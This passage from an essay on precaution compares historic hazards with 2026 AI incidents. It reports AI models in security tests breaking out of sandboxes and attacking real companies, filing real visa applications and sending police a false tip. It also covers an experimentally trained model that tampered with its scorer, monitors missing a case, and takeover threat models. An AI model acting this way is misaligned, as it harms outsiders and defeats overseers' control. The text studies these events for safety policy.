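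The recombinant DNA case shows that scientists can agree on precautions before a disaster, and can also lift them when the evidence improves. It is weaker evidence of how well the precautions would have worked against a dangerous organism, because the fears turned out to be largely unfounded.

### Reactors that outgrew their containment

Nuclear engineers also began with containment. In the late 1940s a committee of scientists advised the Atomic Energy Commission to build reactors far from cities, with an empty zone around each. When a laboratory near Schenectady, New York, wanted a large reactor close to its staff, its scientists proposed enclosing the reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere. The commission accepted, and containment buildings became standard for civilian power stations.

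A submarine crew at sea could not move away from the reactor, and engineers could not fit a containment building around it, so designers tried to prevent accidents instead. They built parts to withstand far more heat and pressure than they expected, and added backup systems. By the late 1950s, civilian reactors had to have both containment and these preventive measures. The commission required the containment building to withstand the worst accident it considered credible.

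The largest reactor operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but in 1966 power companies ordered 21 reactors about six times as powerful. If the core of one of these melted, it might burn through the reactor vessel and the floor of the building. Engineers considered putting a water-cooled steel "core catcher" underneath, but it would not have helped if the building burst from high pressure. In 1967 the commission decided to rely mainly on preventing meltdowns, because it could no longer promise to contain one.

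Preventing every possible accident is harder than containing the worst one, because engineers have to think of all the ways an accident could begin. Prevention is also harder to test. A deliberate meltdown in a remote place would show only one of the many courses a meltdown could take, and might contaminate a large area. Engineers ran some tests on small reactors, but they had to calculate the overall risk. In 1975 a government-sponsored study led by Norman Rasmussen put the chance of the worst plausible accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. The American Physical Society objected that the uncertainties were too large for such confidence, and experts were still arguing about the study ten years later.

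| Hazard | Could people contain the harm? | Could they test the danger safely? | What US regulators had done by 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Rarely, because use was so widespread | Partly, mostly on animals | Learned from harm, then began to screen new chemicals |
| Nuclear reactors | Small ones, but not large ones reliably | Only in parts | Relied on containment, then mainly on prevention |
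| Recombinant DNA | Largely | Yes, for the main fears | Restricted research, tested the fears, relaxed the rules |
| Ozone loss | No | Only parts of the theory | Banned the uses that were easiest to give up |
| Greenhouse warming | No | No | Paid for research |

In M&W's best case, containment made it safe to run the tests that showed how much containment was necessary. Without containment, people cannot safely make the mistakes they would learn from. If they cannot test a danger, they have no good way to tell whether their precautions are excessive or far too weak.

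### A record without catastrophes

Morone and Woodhouse chose their cases because no catastrophe had happened. They wanted to explain a good record, so they did not compare these technologies with similar ones that had gone badly wrong. The same record could have come from careful regulators or from careless ones who were lucky. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge this, and attribute the record partly to sensible strategies, partly to luck, and partly to harm that had not yet appeared.

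Limiting the study to the United States also made the record look better. In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. The disaster did not count against American regulation, although Union Carbide was an American company. The book also leaves out military technology, which it describes as almost certainly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

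Most of the five hazards were not one-shot risks either. Farmers and regulators learned about the dangers of pesticides from dead bees, sick workers and contaminated apples, and replaced some of the worst products. This took decades, but the country survived the errors. The recombinant DNA and reactor cases are more relevant because people in both fields took precautions against disasters they had never seen.

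In their chapter on climate, Morone and Woodhouse underestimated how soon warming would cause harm. In 1985 they thought it was at least half a century away, but by 2024 the world was about 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, and heatwaves and heavy rain had become more severe. They were right, however, that governments would find it very hard to give up fossil fuels. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but global emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024.

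### From ozone theory to ozone treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could rise to this layer, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

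Researchers could not test this on the whole atmosphere, but they could check separate steps. By late 1975, they had used weather balloons to detect CFCs at the predicted heights and show that they disappeared higher up. Laboratory experiments showed that ultraviolet light releases their chlorine. Ozone levels varied so much from day to day and place to place that most scientists thought they could not detect a loss of less than about 5%.

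The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured any damage. Manufacturers protested that the government was acting on an unproven theory. But people could easily do without CFC sprays, and the government let companies keep using the gases in refrigerators, where substitutes were not as good. Sweden, Canada, Norway and Denmark also restricted sprays, but most of Europe did not.

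Scientists then became less worried. In 1979 the National Research Council estimated that the world would eventually lose 16.5% of its ozone if emissions continued at the same rate. It lowered the estimate to 6–12% in 1982, and then to only 2–4%. Writing in 1985, Morone and Woodhouse noted new research that again suggested a loss closer to 15%. They still thought the damage might be somewhat less than scientists had first expected, and that effective international action was improbable.

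In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. This hole had been opening over Antarctica while the official estimates of ozone loss were falling. The computer models had not predicted it because they left out chemical reactions on the surface of icy clouds.

In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed it while scientists were still gathering the evidence that chlorine from these chemicals had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, Antarctic ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

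Countries took some precautions to protect the ozone layer before they saw damage and much stronger ones afterwards. The ozone hole was alarming but survivable, and it appeared over an almost uninhabited continent. It also helped that only a few companies made CFCs and they could develop substitutes. Without the hole, governments might have trusted the reassuring estimates for many more years.

### Calculation instead of trials

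In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to colleagues working on the atomic bomb at Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread until it had burned the whole atmosphere. The physicists had no milder version of this disaster to observe, but Hans Bethe calculated that it would not happen.

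Such a reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. A later report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates at different temperatures. They did not know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made assumptions that favoured ignition. Even so, in their calculations the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. But they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable. Their report is dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion.

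The calculation was right, but weapons physicists also made serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected total of about six. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

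Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the risk also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong. The total is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, the same figure as in the Rasmussen study. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be one in 1,000, the total is

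(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times higher than the argument's own figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so reducing the first figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Careful checking that made a flaw ten times less likely would reduce the total to about one in ten million.

A second argument that reaches the same conclusion in a different way can help even more. If it also has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first argument's, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But arguments, like safeguards, can fail for a shared reason. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the total risk is about one in ten million.

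Ord and colleagues applied their reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. Physicists had argued from theory that this would not happen. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and that dense stars have survived them. These collisions were in effect many earlier trials of the same experiment, including some in places where nobody's existence depended on the result.

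The least reliable number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because nobody can measure it for an event that has never happened. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this chance may be small. If it is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total risk is only about two in a billion. A pessimist could use the formula to object to almost anything by choosing a high value. The formula is more useful as a check on overconfidence. Someone who claims a risk of one in a billion should also be able to explain why a mistake in the reasoning is so unlikely.

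### A quarantine with nothing to catch

In the 1960s some scientists worried that astronauts might bring dangerous microbes back from the Moon. Most of them thought this very unlikely, but nobody had examined a piece of the Moon. NASA built a special laboratory in Houston, where the returning crews were to stay until three weeks after leaving the lunar surface. Staff exposed mice, quail, fish, insects and plants to lunar dust to see whether any fell ill.

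The Apollo 11 quarantine leaked from the beginning. The capsule vented cabin air as it descended to the Pacific in July 1969, and a swimmer opened the hatch at sea. NASA had considered lifting the capsule onto a ship with the crew sealed inside, but judged this too dangerous for the astronauts. The historian Dagomar Degroot (2023), who examined the programme's records, also found that equipment in the quarantine laboratory failed repeatedly, exposing about two dozen workers to lunar material.

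Nobody fell ill, because there was no life on the Moon. The result would have been the same without a quarantine, so it doesn't show whether the quarantine worked. NASA stopped quarantining crews after Apollo 14. The quarantine shows that a government will spend money to guard against a danger that most experts consider remote. But NASA gave up part of the precaution when it conflicted with the astronauts' immediate safety.

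### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but several laboratories had been trying to, partly out of curiosity about the origin of life.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might cause an unprecedented disaster. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to support research aimed at creating one. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked on mirror cells herself and stopped.

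Several of these scientists had first expected a mirror bacterium to be harmless, because it would starve on ordinary food or be unable to infect anyone. They changed their minds after comparing evidence from different fields. Microbiologists knew that ordinary bacteria can live on some nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Immunologists knew that the body recognises many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and has to cut up their proteins before it can mount a full response. The body's enzymes mostly cannot cut mirror proteins, which had provoked little or no antibody response in earlier experiments. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect mirror ones. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies.

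Some of these inferences may be wrong. Other chemists have argued that the danger is remote and that alarm could hold back useful research. But it would be hard to settle the question by experiment, as biologists did with recombinant DNA. They could feed weakened bacteria to volunteers because they were confident that a bad result would be survivable. The most direct test here would require making a mirror bacterium, which might be impossible to remove from the environment if it escaped and spread.

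A ban would disrupt relatively little at this stage. The scientists estimated that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade, and no industry depends on one. Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists did not ask for this work to stop. The case even comes close to meeting Wildavsky's strict condition, since the danger is fairly specific and the remedy is not to build the organism.

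At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed where research on mirror life should stop. One difficult case is a mirror *ribosome*, a mirror version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists included mirror life among the dangers it considered when setting its Doomsday Clock, and noted that the international community still had no plan for dealing with it. Prevention then depended mainly on scientists and funders choosing not to proceed. That choice will become harder to enforce as the techniques improve and more laboratories can do the work.

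## What has been learned from AI incidents so far?

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked their colleagues not to build them, whereas AI developers have kept building stronger models and testing them as they go. In 2026 some of these tests went wrong and affected outsiders, but everyone involved could try again afterwards. These incidents give a first indication of how well proxy learning works with AI, because we can ask who noticed each failure, how long that took, what cause they found and whether anyone else learned from it.

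### How one disclosure led to another

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the attack had come from one of its tests, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI had instructed its models to attempt advanced hacking inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

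Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reacted by searching the records of its own security tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped the tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three break-ins. It began notifying the affected companies on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

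In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records.
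- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used passwords from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach at first had noticed anything.

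The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 test runs to 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

Before July, Anthropic had mostly checked only a sample of its test records, and only afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six:

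1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06.

Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more often than not. Anthropic found them because another company's failure prompted it to look at everything.

This is a clear and fast case of vicarious learning. Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure, so timing is not the only evidence of a connection. In 1974, by contrast, United Airlines' warning about a mountain near Washington had still not reached TWA six weeks later.

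Other companies had similar incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers quickly identified cases that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. But companies were sometimes slow to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests by an outside lab. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics, waited a month, and then emailed the government at a general public address. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

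### Faulty tests or reckless models?

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in how people had set up the tests. The models were told there was no internet, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

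Six weeks later the company revised this explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from particular points in the test records, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system.

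Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two faults of their own. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task (*biased reasoning*), and they had continued even when this could do harm (*recklessness*). Anthropic also admitted that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about themselves.

The reruns also made the incident much less reassuring. When researchers restarted the research model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been lucky. In Dillon's terms, Anthropic first read this near miss as resilient and later as more vulnerable. AI developers can roughly replay an incident to see how often a model makes the same choice. This is a large advantage over nuclear analysts, who cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis to see how often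 Arkhipov refuses. Anthropic could correct its first explanation without another accident, whereas De Havilland's first explanation for the Comet crashes lasted until another aircraft broke up.

Tests in Britain provide separate evidence about the models' conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 such actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents together. An accidentally open connection cannot explain these actions, although the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. AISI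 discovered the incident itself, published it on 4 August, and no longer allows internet access by default in its security tests.

Both explanations are partly right. Anthropic still thinks its four incidents would not have happened in properly sealed environments. But if the models behave well only when they cannot misbehave, sealing the environment is the only safeguard.

Some of the other safeguards might also have failed. Anthropic checked whether its monitoring programs would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but one that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it, too, to treat the environment as a simulation. This is a common-cause failure, in which the same bad argument undermines both the model's restraint and the monitor.

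### Warnings before the break-ins

Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing after calling it unethical. Another model, Mythos Preview, searched a computer for users' passwords. The company had published these findings, but its pre-release tests gave no sign of anything as serious as the break-ins. None of its security exercises had combined conflicting signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

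This resembles the shuttle's foam, a known fault that had not yet done much damage. But Anthropic had acted on the fault, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its tasks for higher scores. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as defective. Some defective tasks remained in use, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

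To see how such tasks affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 of them. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with the program that scored it. The same model did not behave nearly as badly before this training, and neither did several of the company's public models. The experiment shows that defective training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

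After the fixes, security tests run without an internet connection by default, and testers must check that the environment is isolated before each test. A monitor can stop a run in progress. Instructions must tell the model what it is not allowed to do rather than what it is unable to do, because a false statement about the environment had contributed to the confusion. Anthropic requires outside testers to follow the same rules when they run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

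It also tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still a high rate. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may be weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

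### Twenty visa applications

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed some less serious incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

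In another test, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The police marked it as spam and never investigated it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝家丑* (2026). The tip arrived on 18 July, but Anthropic noticed it only in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also lists cases in which models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access code, and used link shorteners to escape limits on a web tool. The company considered these far less severe than the break-ins.

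The visa case may be less dangerous than the break-ins, but it is more informative about learning. Opus 4.7 and the research model had also turned to real targets when they could not reach the intended ones. Anthropic understood this pattern by 31 August, when it advised security testers to make sure that every exercise has a solution, because models that get stuck often look for another way. One visa application dates from May and the other nineteen from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). One of the company's models was therefore making much the same mistake with government forms while the company was working out the lesson for hacking exercises.

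The response to the October cases was broader. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This should prevent similar accidents in those tests, but it does not change how a model behaves when a customer gives it web access.

### The Chinese ship

The potentially most serious incident occurred in spring 2026, when the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified the materials on board. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays this from CNN, whose source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN published the story months later, in September.

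The claim about war comes from one unnamed source, so we should treat it with caution. If the account is right, the chatbot stayed within its instructions but gave a wrong answer, and people began to act on it. Better sandboxes would not help with this, but a rule that someone must confirm such a report with independent evidence might, as radar did for Petrov.

A leak is also a poor way to pass on a lesson. Other armed forces can learn from it that the danger exists, but to copy whatever prevented the interception, they would need to know who caught the mistake, how, and whether the same check would work next time.

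### Who has to report an incident?

Public databases are the oldest part of the reporting system. The AI Incident Database collects published reports of harm and near harm, and lists the British tests as incident 1633, with four reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates *incidents*, where harm has occurred, from *hazards*, where it plausibly could. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) did not count the government's order as an incident, because it concerned harm that might happen. Both databases can include near misses only after somebody has made them public, so Anthropic's break-in of January could not have appeared in either before September.

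Laws can require companies to report what the public doesn't know. Those that exist define incidents narrowly.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who receives the report | How fast | Near misses? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, OECD monitor | Incidents already in public reports | The public | No deadline | Yes | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Not clearly | In force |
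| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Rarely | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same as California | State authorities | 72 hours | Rarely | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| White House demand | Incidents involving developers' models | Federal officials | Immediately | Unclear | No clear basis in federal law |
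| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | "Control incidents" | The three agencies | No legal deadline | Yes | Voluntary |

California's law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta find that no break-in so far has clearly met the states' definition. A company could therefore obey the law without reporting any of them.

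The European definition has a similar gap. It covers death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, which arguably leaves out the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

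The White House demand is the best-documented case of an incident changing policy. After Anthropic's October disclosure, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to report and correct security failures, citing the misuse of government systems, according to 中新经纬's *美国政府强制人工智能公司报告安全漏洞，AI曾虚报凶杀案线索，还提交签证申请* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. A few days later, the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these reports.

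The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for AI incidents. The visa applications did not necessarily lead to these practices, since agencies rarely write such a document in a week. The applications also cannot explain the White House accord, in which six companies committed to controls and audits, because the companies signed it on 29 September, before Anthropic's disclosure.

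The agencies' definition fits the events of 2026 much better than the state laws do. As Hoefer explains, a *control incident* occurs when an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricks the model into doing this, the event belongs to another category. A *near miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

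Under the practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The practices come closer than the other schemes to describing how to learn from an incident, but they are voluntary.

### From reports to lessons

Collecting incident reports improves safety only if people also find the right cause, change something and check whether the change worked. Matias and Zhang point out that there are no agreed standards for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, a problem that airline investigators do not face when they examine wreckage.

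Another weakness is that developers have largely investigated themselves. Both OpenAI and Anthropic brought in METR, and Anthropic gave it wide access to records and allowed employees to share confidential information. That is closer to a crash investigation, but Anthropic did so voluntarily. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree.

Honest reports can also hurt the companies that write them. Hoefer notes that a good report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what someone suing the company would want. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Pilots who report mistakes to NASA receive some protection from penalties, and AI companies may need similar protection before they will report near misses voluntarily.

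There is still a fair case that companies learned from the incidents of 2026. Anthropic searched its records within two days of another company's disclosure, publicly corrected its own explanation and published the full record of the Mythos 5 attack so that others could study it. OpenAI published a technical report. According to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, OpenAI also isolated the research model at the centre of its incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Holding back a training run is expensive, so OpenAI was not just trying to improve its public image.

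The opposing case is that companies chose what to disclose and mostly fixed only the part that had failed. Google spoke publicly when a newspaper asked. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved in its October cases, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it makes the cases harder for others to check. The August visa applications suggest that even a single company may be slow to apply a lesson from one kind of test to another.

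The evidence for learning is strongest where a new failure looked like the last one. OpenAI's break-in led Anthropic to look for other break-ins, and it found them. The evidence is weaker where the same fault appeared in a different form. Madsen and colleagues found a similar pattern among airlines.

We cannot tell from the number of reported incidents whether AI risks are being managed better. Companies disclosed many more incidents in the second half of 2026 than before, but they had also started searching hundreds of millions of records. A company that stopped searching would soon report fewer incidents, even if its models behaved no better. It would be more useful to know how often models exceed their instructions per thousand comparable runs, and whether that rate falls in kinds of work where no incident has yet occurred.

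Such figures would also leave out much of the world's AI use. Many people use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what happens. In June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law misses risks from smaller models and the agents people build with them, because it applies to models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train.

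Even at the large companies, the investigations depended on the records the models had left behind. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four break-ins. Its researchers could read what each model had done and the reasons, however unreliable, that it had written down. They would have had much less evidence if a model had hidden its actions.

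## Would lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to one that could not be stopped?

Anthropic could investigate its break-ins because it still had the models, the records and an off switch. Some researchers expect that nobody will be able to switch off some future AI systems. If such a system turned against people, no investigation would follow, so developers would have to rely on what they had learned from weaker systems.

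Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, think this will not be enough. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about *superintelligence*, AI that would outthink all of humanity combined. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to defeat humanity, so developers can test them, fail and try again. In the second, a system could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align the system, which means giving it the goals they intend, during the first period. That *alignment* then has to hold in the second, under conditions in which nobody has tested it.

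The *first critical try* is the first time an AI system, or a group of them, could permanently disempower humanity if it tried. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first let Bob play dictator in a small town. But Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. His good behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

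Developers might try to read an AI system's internal states and predict what it would do if it really could take over. Their prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, and they could not have tested that theory on a system as capable as this one. They might also trick a weaker system into believing that it could take over, but then they would only learn about systems that can be fooled in this way.

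### Two spacecraft

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) explained the argument again because he thought other AI researchers kept misunderstanding it. Most of the essay is about older projects that allowed no second attempt.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had expected something to go wrong, so they had made it possible to change the software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any to correct the mistake. NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky compares such a repair mechanism to an aircraft's wings, which keep the plane up but don't make it weightless.

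The Mars Observer, launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million, lost contact with Earth eleven months later, three days before it should have entered orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the flight, and exploded when the spacecraft prepared to fire its engine. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that this knowledge brought the mission close to success but did not prevent its failure.

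These cases show that experience and repair mechanisms make a one-shot project easier but don't make it repeatable. They are weaker evidence of how hard the remaining problem is. Yudkowsky chose failures, and one of them, Viking 1, could be counted as a success, since it landed at the first attempt and NASA had planned for only 90 days on the surface. NASA also survived the loss of the Mars Observer, and put copies of some of its instruments on another probe, Mars Global Surveyor, which worked in orbit for nine years. That probe failed in 2006 after engineers sent a command to the wrong memory address, and Viking 1 had failed in much the same way in 1982.

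Yudkowsky also replies to people who say that AI developers will get many tries. In 1940, French soldiers had many chances to fight German ones, but France had only one chance to prevent its defeat. He is right that parts of a project can be repeatable when the whole is not, but Germany also had only one attempt at that invasion, and it worked. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point with a bottle of water. The first sip is a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries about it. Having only one try determines how bad a failure would be, and people need other evidence to judge how likely failure is.

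Yudkowsky and Soares find that evidence in how little developers understand their own systems. *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the supplement, contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers knew every part of the spacecraft and could trace the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. Anthropic's inability to find a single root cause for its models' biased reasoning fits this description fairly well.

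### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, accepts that there will be a critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objected that Yudkowsky often conflated this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Researchers can build small models that show particular failures, and they can study whether a model would change its behaviour to deceive its developers without waiting for one that could do so successfully.

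In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies ever holding the stronger view. If so, the two sides agree that people can learn something beforehand but disagree about whether it will be enough. One reader commented that this is a question of degree and historical analogies cannot settle it.

Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. An airline loses customers when its planes crash, but an AI company might have a model that serves its customers very well and would still act against them if it got the chance. Christiano concluded that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

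### Could the critical try be avoided?

Carlsmith asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. There will be one if AI systems gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning they could disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would defeat humanity | Could people prevent it from arising? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting alone | Perhaps, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
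| Coordination | Several agents acting together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seizing power within a short period, without a common plan | Harder still, because preventing the agents from communicating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents doing so over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

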